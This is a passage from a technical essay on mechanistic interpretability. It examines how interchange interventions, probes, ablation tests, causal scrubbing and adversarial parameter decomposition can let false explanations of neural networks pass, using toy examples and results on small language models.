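$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

The first two units are both zero only when the first pair matches, so a natural hypothesis is that they hold $B_1$ and the other two hold $B_2$. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a base input while replacing part of its activation with the value from a source input. Here the researcher copies the first two units:

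| Run | Input | Hidden units | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | true | true | true |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | false | false | true |
| Base with $B_1$ from source | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | false | true | false |

Both inputs give "true" on their own, but the swap gives "false", as the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's.

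Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Distributed alignment search, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies to a Llama language model, therefore learns a change of coordinates. If $\phi$ is an invertible map and $S$ is the set of new coordinates assigned to a variable, the altered activation is

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\;\phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

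Training adjusts $\phi$, but not the network, until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs. Usually $\phi$ is a rotation or something close to it. The objective contains only a fit term, so the restriction on $\phi$ is the only protection against a degenerate explanation.

### A map that does part of the work

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. One unit, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches. Another, $D_2$, already holds the final answer, and the output copies it. No unit records whether the second pair matches.

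A non-linear map can still find $B_2$. Let $a\leftrightarrow b$ be 1 if $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The map sends $(D_1,D_2)$ to $(D_1,\,D_1\leftrightarrow D_2)$, and the second coordinate always equals $B_2$. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so $(D_1,D_2)=(1,1)$, and both differ in the source, so $(D_1,D_2)=(0,1)$. The map turns these into $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Copying $B_1$ from the source gives $(0,1)$, which the inverse map turns into $D_1=0$ and $D_2=0\leftrightarrow1=0$. The output is 0, as the algorithm predicts.

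Yet $D_1$ has no effect on this circuit's output, so swapping it alone would have left the output at 1. The output changed because the inverse map carried out the algorithm's last step itself, comparing $B_1$ with $B_2$ and writing the result into $D_2$. Every possible swap succeeds in the same way, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

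### The arbitrary-map theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function at each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
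- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for randomly initialized transformers (the usual architecture of language models). The third can fail in some language models but seems to hold in most.

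The proof numbers the inputs and builds a lookup table. If a layer has one coordinate for the variable and one spare coordinate, the map sends the activation for input 17 to $(17,17)$ and the activation for input 42 to $(42,42)$. Either coordinate identifies the input, and therefore the variable's value. Swapping the variable from input 42 into input 17 gives $(42,17)$, a hybrid that no input produces. The hybrid contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap, and the inverse map sends it to an unused activation that makes the network give that output. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are uncountably many because the network is continuous, so every hybrid can have its own.

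Geiger and colleagues see this as a stronger version of an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that physical systems trivially implement computations if the definition of implementation is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the definition, because the map does let a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implemented algorithm explains the network's behaviour, and think a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. That seems right, so a perfect interchange score on familiar inputs is not enough to establish an explanation.

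### Random networks and planted algorithms

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a map. To test whether it would, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and compared them with linear ones. On the equality task, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network than in the earlier layers, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early on. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. In networks with random weights, the most flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

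The maps did poorly on an unusual algorithm that copies the first object into its only internal variable and does everything else in the final step. After training on 1.28 million swaps, no map scored far above 50 per cent, even on those same swaps. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored above 99 per cent on them, as one would expect if it were memorizing swaps and lacked the capacity to memorize 1.28 million.

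The language-model experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records which of the two names is repeated as the giver. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, although those models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last condition. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every checkpoint. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model did.

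Those tests used new sentences but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the largest model with random weights. On the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The maps that had succeeded on random weights had therefore relied on particular names, much as a lookup table would.

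They also trained small networks to use one of two known algorithms for the same task, which was to answer "true" if the second of three pairs matches and at least one of the others does too. The first algorithm checks whether pairs one and two both match and whether pairs two and three both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The second checks whether pair two matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, and requires both. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored near-perfectly in the layer that held it, while the alternative scored about 75 per cent in one case and 65 per cent in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost equally.

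This is the paper's best evidence for linear maps, but the set-up favored them. The training method stored each variable in its own group of units, where a linear map could always find it. The experiment doesn't show how linear maps perform when a network encodes a variable non-linearly.

### The same problem in probing

Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize. Its control task gives each distinct word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and the word keeps that label wherever it appears. A probe can learn this only by recognizing each word and memorizing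 its label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

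The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task and differ clearly only on the control. The control can also reverse the ranking of two layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, because each word has a single label. The real task is different, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely explanation is that activations contain the word's identity, so they account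 for part of the probe's accuracy on the control task.

A control works best when it tests for the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover an answer when patched in. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

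*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the network might not use it. Interventions were supposed to show whether it does, but a flexible alignment map has the same problem as a flexible probe.

### An illusion with a linear map

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that doesn't need a non-linear map. Changing the activation along some direction can switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which alters the output as if a feature had changed.

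A toy network with three units shows how. The feature $x$ is either 1 or −1. The first unit equals $x$, and so does the second, but the output ignores the second. The third is zero on every input, although the output would respond to it:

$$\text{output}=u_1+2u_3$$

The activation is $(-1,-1,0)$ when $x=-1$ and $(1,1,0)$ when $x=1$. Swapping only the component along the direction $(0,1,1)$, with the first activation as the base and the second as the source, gives $(-1,0,1)$. The output changes from −1 to 1, exactly as if $x$ had changed. The opposite swap also works, so this direction has an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. But $u_1$, the only unit that normally drives the output, keeps its base value. The swap takes the information about $x$ from the second unit and changes the output through the third. Swapping either of these units alone leaves the output unchanged.

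*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion is too broad and also covers intuitive, desirable explanations. An ignored component is not enough to make an explanation illusory. In the toy network, the direction $(1,1,0)$ also includes the ignored second unit, but swapping along it gives $(1,1,0)$, the network's ordinary activation for $x=1$. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that appeared in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. This part of the dispute is about how often illusions occur, and both sides can accept that a perfect score is compatible with an illusion. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching remains usable with additional evidence.

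One kind of evidence is whether the altered activation resembles the network's natural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) considers projecting the altered activation onto averages of natural activations from the intended class. In the toy network this would remove the dormant pathway, but it would also produce the right output whichever direction the researcher had swapped, because the only natural activation for $x=1$ is $(1,1,0)$. Measuring how far the altered activation is from natural ones, without correcting it, avoids that problem.

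### Which restrictions help

Requiring linear maps rules out the comparison in the $D_1$ and $D_2$ circuit and most of the freedom in the theorem. It also fits much of the evidence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. But the requirement assumes that the network's encoding is linear, so a low score could mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the encoding isn't linear. The requirement also doesn't prevent the dormant-pathway illusion. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task.

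Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a good defence against lookup tables, as the experiment with new names showed, but a weaker one against a map that has learned a general rule. The map in the $D_1$ and $D_2$ circuit works for every input, so no held-out set would expose it. Requiring the map's outputs to stay close to natural activations wouldn't stop a lookup table, because the map could send each hybrid to a point extremely close to an ordinary activation that already gives the required output.

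Limiting the map's complexity adds the penalty that the objective lacks. In the largest Pythia model, early checkpoints needed deeper maps to reach perfect accuracy, but one- and two-layer maps were enough later in training. The complexity needed to reach a given score is therefore informative in addition to the score itself. But nobody has a principled way to choose the cut-off, and the map in the $D_1$ and $D_2$ circuit needs only a single comparison, so a limit loose enough to be useful might well allow it. The algorithm has to be simple too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself under the identity map, so a simple map can still give an explanation that only relabels the model.

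An adversary that picks the worst pair of inputs to swap would help expose imperfect maps. It could have found the unfamiliar names that broke the maps for random models, though a fixed test with new names was enough to reveal that failure. It can't expose the theorem's map, which has zero error for every input and every combination of swaps. It would do better if it could also set the coordinates to values that no input produces, which the theorem doesn't cover. Many lookup tables would then fail, but a faithful map might fail too if the network behaves erratically on activations it never normally has. The map in the $D_1$ and $D_2$ circuit would still pass, since every combination of its two variables already occurs on some input.

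## Ablation tests that a false account can pass

Circuits and parameter components both separate the parts of a network that matter for an output from the parts that don't. The usual test is to ablate all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and check whether the output stays the same. This covers only one of the many ways to remove those parts, and a decomposition invented without looking inside the network can pass it.

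### One invented component per input

Bushnaq and colleagues show how to construct such a decomposition. For every training input $x$, they invent a component $\theta_x$ that reproduces the network's output on $x$ when it is the only component left: $f(x\mid\theta_x)=f(x\mid\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the network's real weights. They give $\theta_x$ a causal importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. They then add one more component, with causal importance 0 on every input, so that all the components sum to $\theta$.

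Suppose a layer has weights $(1,1)$, so it adds its two inputs, and the training set has three examples. Each component in this table must produce one correct output but is otherwise arbitrary.

| Component | Weights | Important on | Its output there | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta_2$ | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta_3$ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
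| Leftover | (−6, 3) | nothing | | |

Each input needs only one component and every output is exact, yet no component contains the rule "add the two inputs".

The leftover component also lets a false account pass a second safeguard. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, require the components to sum to the network's parameters. They point out that this is stricter than asking a circuit to reproduce the network's behaviour, because networks with different parameters can behave identically. The four components above sum to $(1,1)$, so they meet this requirement too.

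Gradually fading the unimportant components doesn't expose a false account if they all fade together. On the input $(1,0)$, setting the three unimportant components to a common strength $r$ gives $1+r(4+2-6)$, which is 1 for every $r$. The false account fails only when the strengths differ. For example, the output is 5 instead of 1 when $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are on and the other two are off.

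Random ablation is enough to reveal this failure. If each unimportant component gets its own random strength between 0 and 1, the mean squared error on $(1,0)$ is about 4.7, which is enough to reject the decomposition. An adversary would find a larger error, since the worst combination of strengths gives 36. Testing on new inputs would also reveal the failure, because they have no component of their own.

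A less crude version might also work on new inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a mechanism that really consists of two subcomponents. A decomposition could replace these with many narrow ones, each matched to a different training activation, and mark only one as important at a time. A new activation close to an old one could then use the old one's subcomponent. Random masks would still reveal that the decomposition is false, because they would turn on many of the narrow subcomponents at once and make the layer's output too large and point in the wrong direction.

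### Two parts that cancel

An ablation test can also miss a part of the network that affects the output if another part cancels its effect. Suppose part A adds 2 to a baseline output of 3 and part B subtracts 2. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the output is $3+2m_A-2m_B$.

| A's mask | B's mask | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

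Removing both parts leaves the output at 3, so both would count as unimportant under the usual test, even though removing either one alone changes the output by 2.

The remedy is to require the output to survive any combination of full and partial ablations of the unimportant parts. As described earlier, a part's mask can lie anywhere between its causal importance $g_c$ and 1. With $r_c$ standing for any number from 0 to 1, the mask is

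$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

The condition is then

$$f\big(x\mid W(r)\big)\approx f\big(x\mid W\big)\quad\text{for every }r$$

where $W$ is the network's original weights and $W(r)$ is the weights after masking. The usual test checks only $r=0$. In the example, the condition holds only if A and B both have an importance of 1.

In the toy network described earlier, Hadad and colleagues treat the one-part circuit as ideal and the five-part circuit, with its two cancelling pairs, as a failure of the search. But the five-part circuit is correct under the any-combination condition, because leaving only one part of a cancelling pair switched on would break the output. The choice of standard depends on whether a researcher wants to find the smallest set of parts that can do the job or to learn which parts they can safely ignore.

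Bushnaq and colleagues want the second because it lets explanations of single inputs be combined. If one set of components explains the output on $x_1$ and another explains it on $x_2$, a network containing both sets should work on both inputs. The invented components fail this test. Together, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have weights $(5,-2)$, which give 5 on the first input and −2 on the second, when both outputs should be 1.

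### Too many combinations to check

Checking every combination of ablations is impossible in practice. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use are important at a typical token. Switching each of the others fully on or off gives about $10^{2940}$ combinations, not counting partial ablations.

Braun and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating each component's importance from gradients. They then ran the network with only the highest-scoring components and trained its output to match the original, which amounts to testing only $r=0$. Because the components might produce the right output by a different computation, they also trained intermediate activations to match in some experiments.

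Even if someone could check every combination, a good explanation might not pass. Suppose a network contains 100 circuits that it isn't using on the current input. Half of them each add 0.01 to the output as noise and the other half each subtract 0.01, so the noise cancels when all of them are on. Switching each one on or off by a coin toss typically shifts the output by about 0.05, but removing only the 50 negative ones shifts it by 0.5. An unrestricted adversary would therefore make these idle circuits look important.

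Bushnaq and colleagues accept that such circuits are slightly involved in the computation, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful. They suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations researchers might realistically want to make, on the inputs they care about. For example, if an engineer removes the components that matter for biology, the model should behave as before on other subjects. This is sensible, but the standard then depends on the application, and nobody has yet worked out what it should be for any particular one.

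### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example using the earlier sentence, "The princess lost her crown", where the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They froze the subcomponents and retrained only the causal importances, looking for the smallest set that predicts "her". The search left six subcomponents when they tested each candidate set only by removing everything outside it, and 150 when they also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks.

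The small graph is easy to read. Four of its six subcomponents take the information that a princess is female and carry it from "princess" to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. The table gives the probability of "her" under three ways of treating the parts outside each graph.

| Graph | Outside parts removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
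|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can promote "her", but they can't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. The adversarial test reveals this because the adversary selectively turns those pathways on. In the first two tests, by contrast, the six seem to account for the whole prediction, and the rest of the network seems to interfere with it.

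Random masks were enough to expose the lookup table, but they fail here. Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned a graph against random masks alone. It kept 14 subcomponents and still gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. A random mask rarely favors one rival pathway while suppressing everything that opposes it, but a search can find such a combination in a few steps.

The score used for pruning makes the experiment harder to interpret. It was the cross-entropy on the word "her" rather than the divergence from the model's full set of predictions. This score keeps improving as the probability of "her" rises past 0.586, so it rewards a graph for being more confident than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this overconfidence as further evidence that the small graphs are unfaithful, but the 150-part graph is even more overconfident. With the outside parts removed, its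 KL divergence from the model must be at least 2.4 nats, compared with at least 0.32 for the six-part graph. The overconfidence therefore can't be due only to the lack of an adversary, and a fixed test of the full distribution would have revealed it in both graphs.

The other difficulty is that the adversary attacks a single sentence and can exploit noise peculiar to it, as in the example of the 100 idle circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the optimisation would otherwise have dropped them. Some may be kept only so that the adversary can't use them as a source of noise. The true number of subcomponents that matter for "her" could be well above six and well below 150, although the collapse to below 0.0005 is too large to dismiss. The larger graph isn't complete either, because 0.443 is still below the model's own probability.

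### Closing a bracket

A second case gives similar results. After `< u , v`, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Pruning with adversarial masks keeps 158 subcomponents, while pruning without them keeps 14. Those 14 predict the bracket correctly on their own but fail completely under adversarial masks.

Some subcomponents in the 158-part graph write the output of the second layer's attention, which carries information from earlier tokens. Removing them from the full model lowers the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model depends on them. Removing them from the graph under adversarial masks lowers it to 0.021. But if everything outside the graph is already off, removing them leaves the probability at about 1.000, and someone using only that test would conclude that the model doesn't need them.

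Here, ordinary ablation of the full model gave almost the same answer as the adversary and took much less work. The ablation worked because the researchers already knew which group to remove. An adversary is more useful when nobody knows where the missing parts are.

### Circuits found with learned masks

Many earlier methods find circuits by learning a mask over a network's weights or components, and then use the mask itself as the ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues think these circuits are very unlikely to withstand adversarial ablation, and therefore unlikely to be faithful. They expect this problem to affect a large fraction of research on identifying subnetworks. They are more cautious in their announcement of the work, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they say the work casts "some doubt" on such subnetworks.

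The cautious version fits the evidence better. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test any of the earlier circuits, and their own examples come from a few short prompts in one small model. Earlier methods usually learned one mask for a set of inputs, which makes it harder to tailor a solution to one sentence. They also masked different units, such as whole attention heads or individual weights.

Some of these methods do use random partial ablations during the search, but these become rare as the search settles. Uniform Gradient Sampling, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), estimates the probability $\theta$ that each connection belongs to the circuit. It gives the connection a random partial strength with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, and otherwise keeps or removes it entirely. At $\theta=0.5$, a quarter of the samples are partial. At $\theta=0.02$, about 2 per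 cent are partial and 97 per cent remove the connection. Near the end, the search therefore mostly tests the chosen circuit with everything else removed together, which is the test that the six-part graph passed.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found large worst-case errors in published circuits, which supports the same suspicion, although the errors came from bad inputs rather than bad masks.

### What a small circuit is good for

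A circuit that fails the adversarial test can still be useful. The six subcomponents for "her" correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the two main pathways of the 150-part graph, so the simpler search found the right part of the model to examine. Ablating just one of the six from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". This is good evidence that the model uses that subcomponent, whether or not the graph is complete.

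The six subcomponents also work on a sentence that the search never used. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed "princess" to "lady", the six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895. This fell to 0.275 under random masks, so a test without an adversary already revealed a weakness on the new sentence. They also pruned a graph for "The prince lost his crown", and again six subcomponents were enough. Running the princess sentence with the prince's six produced "his". This suggests that the model may predict a male pronoun unless something contradicts it, an interesting hypothesis that came from a graph that fails the adversarial test.

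The larger graph is also hard to use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't attempt to understand all 150 subcomponents, and a list that long explains little to most readers. The six-part graph is a reasonable account of which parts are enough to produce this word when the others are off. It becomes a false account when someone uses it to predict what will happen after deleting some of the other parts, or to infer that those parts are idle. A safety audit may need that last inference to establish that nothing else contributes to a behaviour.

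### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests hypotheses about both which activations matter and what information each one carries. It replaces each activation with its value on a different input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. For instance, if an activation supposedly records only whether a name is female, its value on "Mary" can replace its value on "Anna". Activations that supposedly don't matter can take their values from any input. The hypothesis passes if the network performs as well as before.

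This rules out many false accounts, and the replacement values are at least ones that the network really produces. But a false hypothesis can still pass in several ways:

- Cancelling parts can hide each other. Suppose one part contributes $s(x)$ and another contributes $-s(x)$. If both replacements come from the same input $x'$, they still sum to zero and the test detects nothing. Drawing them from two different inputs leaves an error of $s(x')-s(x'')$.
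- Errors can average out. If the score is the mean loss on the correct answers, scrubbing might raise the loss from 0.5 to 0.7 on half the inputs and lower it to 0.3 on the rest. The mean stays at 0.5 even though every prediction has changed. Comparing outputs input by input avoids this.
- The test can't separate two descriptions that group the inputs in the same way. If every female name in the data ends in "a" and no male name does, "female" and "ends in a" allow exactly the same replacements. Adding names that break the pattern would separate them.
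- A hypothesis that calls every activation important, and claims that each one depends on the entire input, permits no replacements at all. It always passes, like the relabelled model.

An adversary that chose the replacement inputs would help with the cancelling parts and, to some extent, with the averages. It would not help with the last two, because those weaknesses come from the data or from the lack of a penalty on hypothesis size.

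### The least damaging replacement

Li and Janson want to measure how much a model loses when it no longer has the information in a component. They argue that most ablations exaggerate this loss because replacing an activation causes damage through both "deletion" and "spoofing", and only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state it never encountered in training.

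Their method, optimal ablation, therefore replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of their losses, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

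Suppose an activation is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, and the network outputs the activation's square, so the correct outputs are 1 and 9. The loss is squared error, and the adversary may choose any replacement value from 0 to 3 separately for each input. The replacements compare as follows.

| Replacement | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| Best constant, about 2.24 | 16 |
| The activation's mean, 2 | 17 |
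| Its value on a random input | 32 |
| Zero | 41 |
| Adversary's choice | 72.5 |

The differences can be larger in a real model. Li and Janson ablated single components of GPT-2 small on the task of identifying which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of that under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. If their argument is right, spoofing causes most of the damage in the other three tests.

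Optimal ablation minimizes the damage from removing a component, while an adversary searches for that damage. Optimal ablation is therefore the better measure of how much a model needs a component's information, but a poor way to show that the component is irrelevant. A component that outputs 5 on every input has an optimal-ablation loss of zero, because the best constant is 5, yet the network might fail without it. The bracket graph seems to contain a similar component. Removing one subcomponent in the last layer essentially destroys the prediction, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to its role in setting the typical size of activations. Removing the other attention outputs in that layer lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.

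Optimal ablation also needs a varied set of inputs. On a single prompt, the best constant is the activation's original value, so every component would appear unimportant. On a narrow set of prompts with the same answer, the constants could store part of the answer that the circuit supposedly computes. Testing the constants on new prompts with different answers would reveal this without an adversary.

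For the same set of allowed replacements, the two methods give lower and upper limits on the damage. If even the least damaging replacement hurts the output, the component's information matters. If the most damaging one does nothing, a researcher can safely ignore the component on the inputs tested. Many components probably fall in between, and whether a circuit should include them depends on how the researcher plans to use the circuit.

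## Training components against an adversary that chooses the ablations

An ablation test run after training can expose a false explanation, but it can't produce a better one. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method behind the graphs for "her" and the closing bracket, makes the test part of training by having an adversary search for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant parts. Bushnaq and colleagues built VPD on their 2025 method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which chose the ablations at random. Comparing the two helps show what the adversary adds.

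### From weights to masks

VPD leaves the original model unchanged and rewrites each of its weight matrices as a sum:

$$W=\sum_{c}\vec U_c\vec V_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each subcomponent's row $\vec V_c^{\top}$ picks out one direction in the incoming activations, and the subcomponent adds a multiple of its column $\vec U_c$ to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, since a network may contain more mechanisms than it has dimensions. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture. Its causal importance is always 0, so the model must work without it.

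*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used a separate tiny network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance $g$ from only how strongly it responded to the input. VPD uses a single transformer for this, which takes as input the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

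As in the any-combination test, each mask is $m=g+(1-g)\,r$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. If $g=0.3$ and $r=0.5$, for example, the mask is 0.65. One training step goes as follows:

1. The original model reads 64 texts of 512 tokens each, and the importance network predicts $g$ for every subcomponent at every token.
2. The training program draws each $r$ at random, runs the model with the resulting masks, and measures the KL divergence from the original predictions.
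3. The adversary adjusts a separate set of $r$ values to increase the divergence, and the program measures it again.
4. Gradient descent changes the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce both divergences, along with three penalties.

SPD has no third step. VPD applies the masks to a random selection of the 24 matrices at each token, so training covers ablations in a single matrix as well as in many at once.

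### Five losses

The table lists the five terms that VPD minimizes. The last column multiplies each term's value at the end of training by its coefficient.

| Loss | Purpose | Coefficient | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Keep predictions the same under the adversary's masks | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Random reconstruction | Keep predictions the same under random masks | 0.5 | 0.12 |
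| Importance minimality | Make few subcomponents important at each token | 0.0002 | 0.22, with the next row |
| Frequency minimality | Make each subcomponent important at few tokens | 0.0001 | |
| Leftover weights | Make the subcomponents add up to the original weights | 10,000,000 | 24.0 |

The last coefficient is large because it multiplies the mean squared size of the leftover weights, which is only 0.0000024. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the coefficient's exact value matters little. They keep the random loss because it stops training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst ablations at the expense of ordinary ones.

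Importance minimality penalizes the sum of $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents. At $p=2$, one subcomponent with an importance of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten with importances of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total, so the penalty does little to push small importances to zero. At $p=0.4$, the single subcomponent still adds 1, but the ten add about 4, so the push toward zero is strong. The penalty is easier to optimize when $p$ is high, so VPD starts at $p=2$ and steadily lowers it to 0.4, a procedure called p-annealing.

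Frequency minimality discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms. Suppose two circuits are each needed at 500 tokens in a batch, with no overlap. Importance minimality gives the same penalty, 1,000, whether one subcomponent contains both circuits or each has its own. If $s$ is a subcomponent's total importance over the batch, the frequency penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. Separating the circuits lowers this from about 9,970 to 8,970. The logarithm has some theoretical motivation, since a frequently used subcomponent needs more precise numbers to keep the total error low, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose it largely by trial and error.

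The importance coefficient needs careful tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly. If it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once, and the result moves towards the relabelled model, which the adversary can't expose.

VPD deliberately omits one obvious loss, the reconstruction error with the importances themselves as masks (that is, with every $r$ at zero). Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if training includes this loss, near-perfect reconstruction by this measure is trivial to achieve, and that this happens in practice. The importance network can read activations from the whole model, so it could compute the answer and switch on a subcomponent that writes it, much as a selector could choose a comma to signal a positive review. The measure is still useful for monitoring VPD, but only because training doesn't optimize it.

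### Searching for the worst masks

The adversary uses projected gradient ascent. It calculates how the divergence would change with each $r$, adjusts every $r$ in the direction that increases the divergence, and moves any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer bound.

Suppose two unimportant parts cancel and the squared error is $(r_1-r_2)^2$. At $(0.6, 0.5)$, the error is 0.01 and the gradient is $(0.2, -0.2)$. With a step size of 1, the adversary moves to $(0.8, 0.3)$, where the error is 0.25 and the gradient is $(1, -1)$. The next step leads to $(1.8, -0.7)$, which the adversary clips to $(1, 0)$. After these two steps, the error is 1, the largest possible value.

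Random masks give this pair an average squared error of 1/6, so they would expose it too. But the gap between the average and worst-case error grows quickly with the number of pairs. If 100 such pairs contribute to the same output, the average squared error under random masks is about 17 and the worst is 10,000. This helps explain why random masks were enough for many of the toy models in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* but caused problems in language models. If the error were exactly zero over unlimited random masks, the model would be robust to every ablation, but training never reaches zero error.

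Starting a new search on every batch would take a lot of compute, since each update requires another pass through the model. VPD therefore keeps the adversary's values of $r$ from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch throughout the 400,000 steps of training. The old values remain a good starting point because the decomposition changes only slightly between steps.

This shortcut could fail if the decomposition learned to withstand the masks the adversary was stuck on. The training loss would then be low even if other masks still did great damage. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on every batch and run it for more steps.

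### When the adversary is too strong

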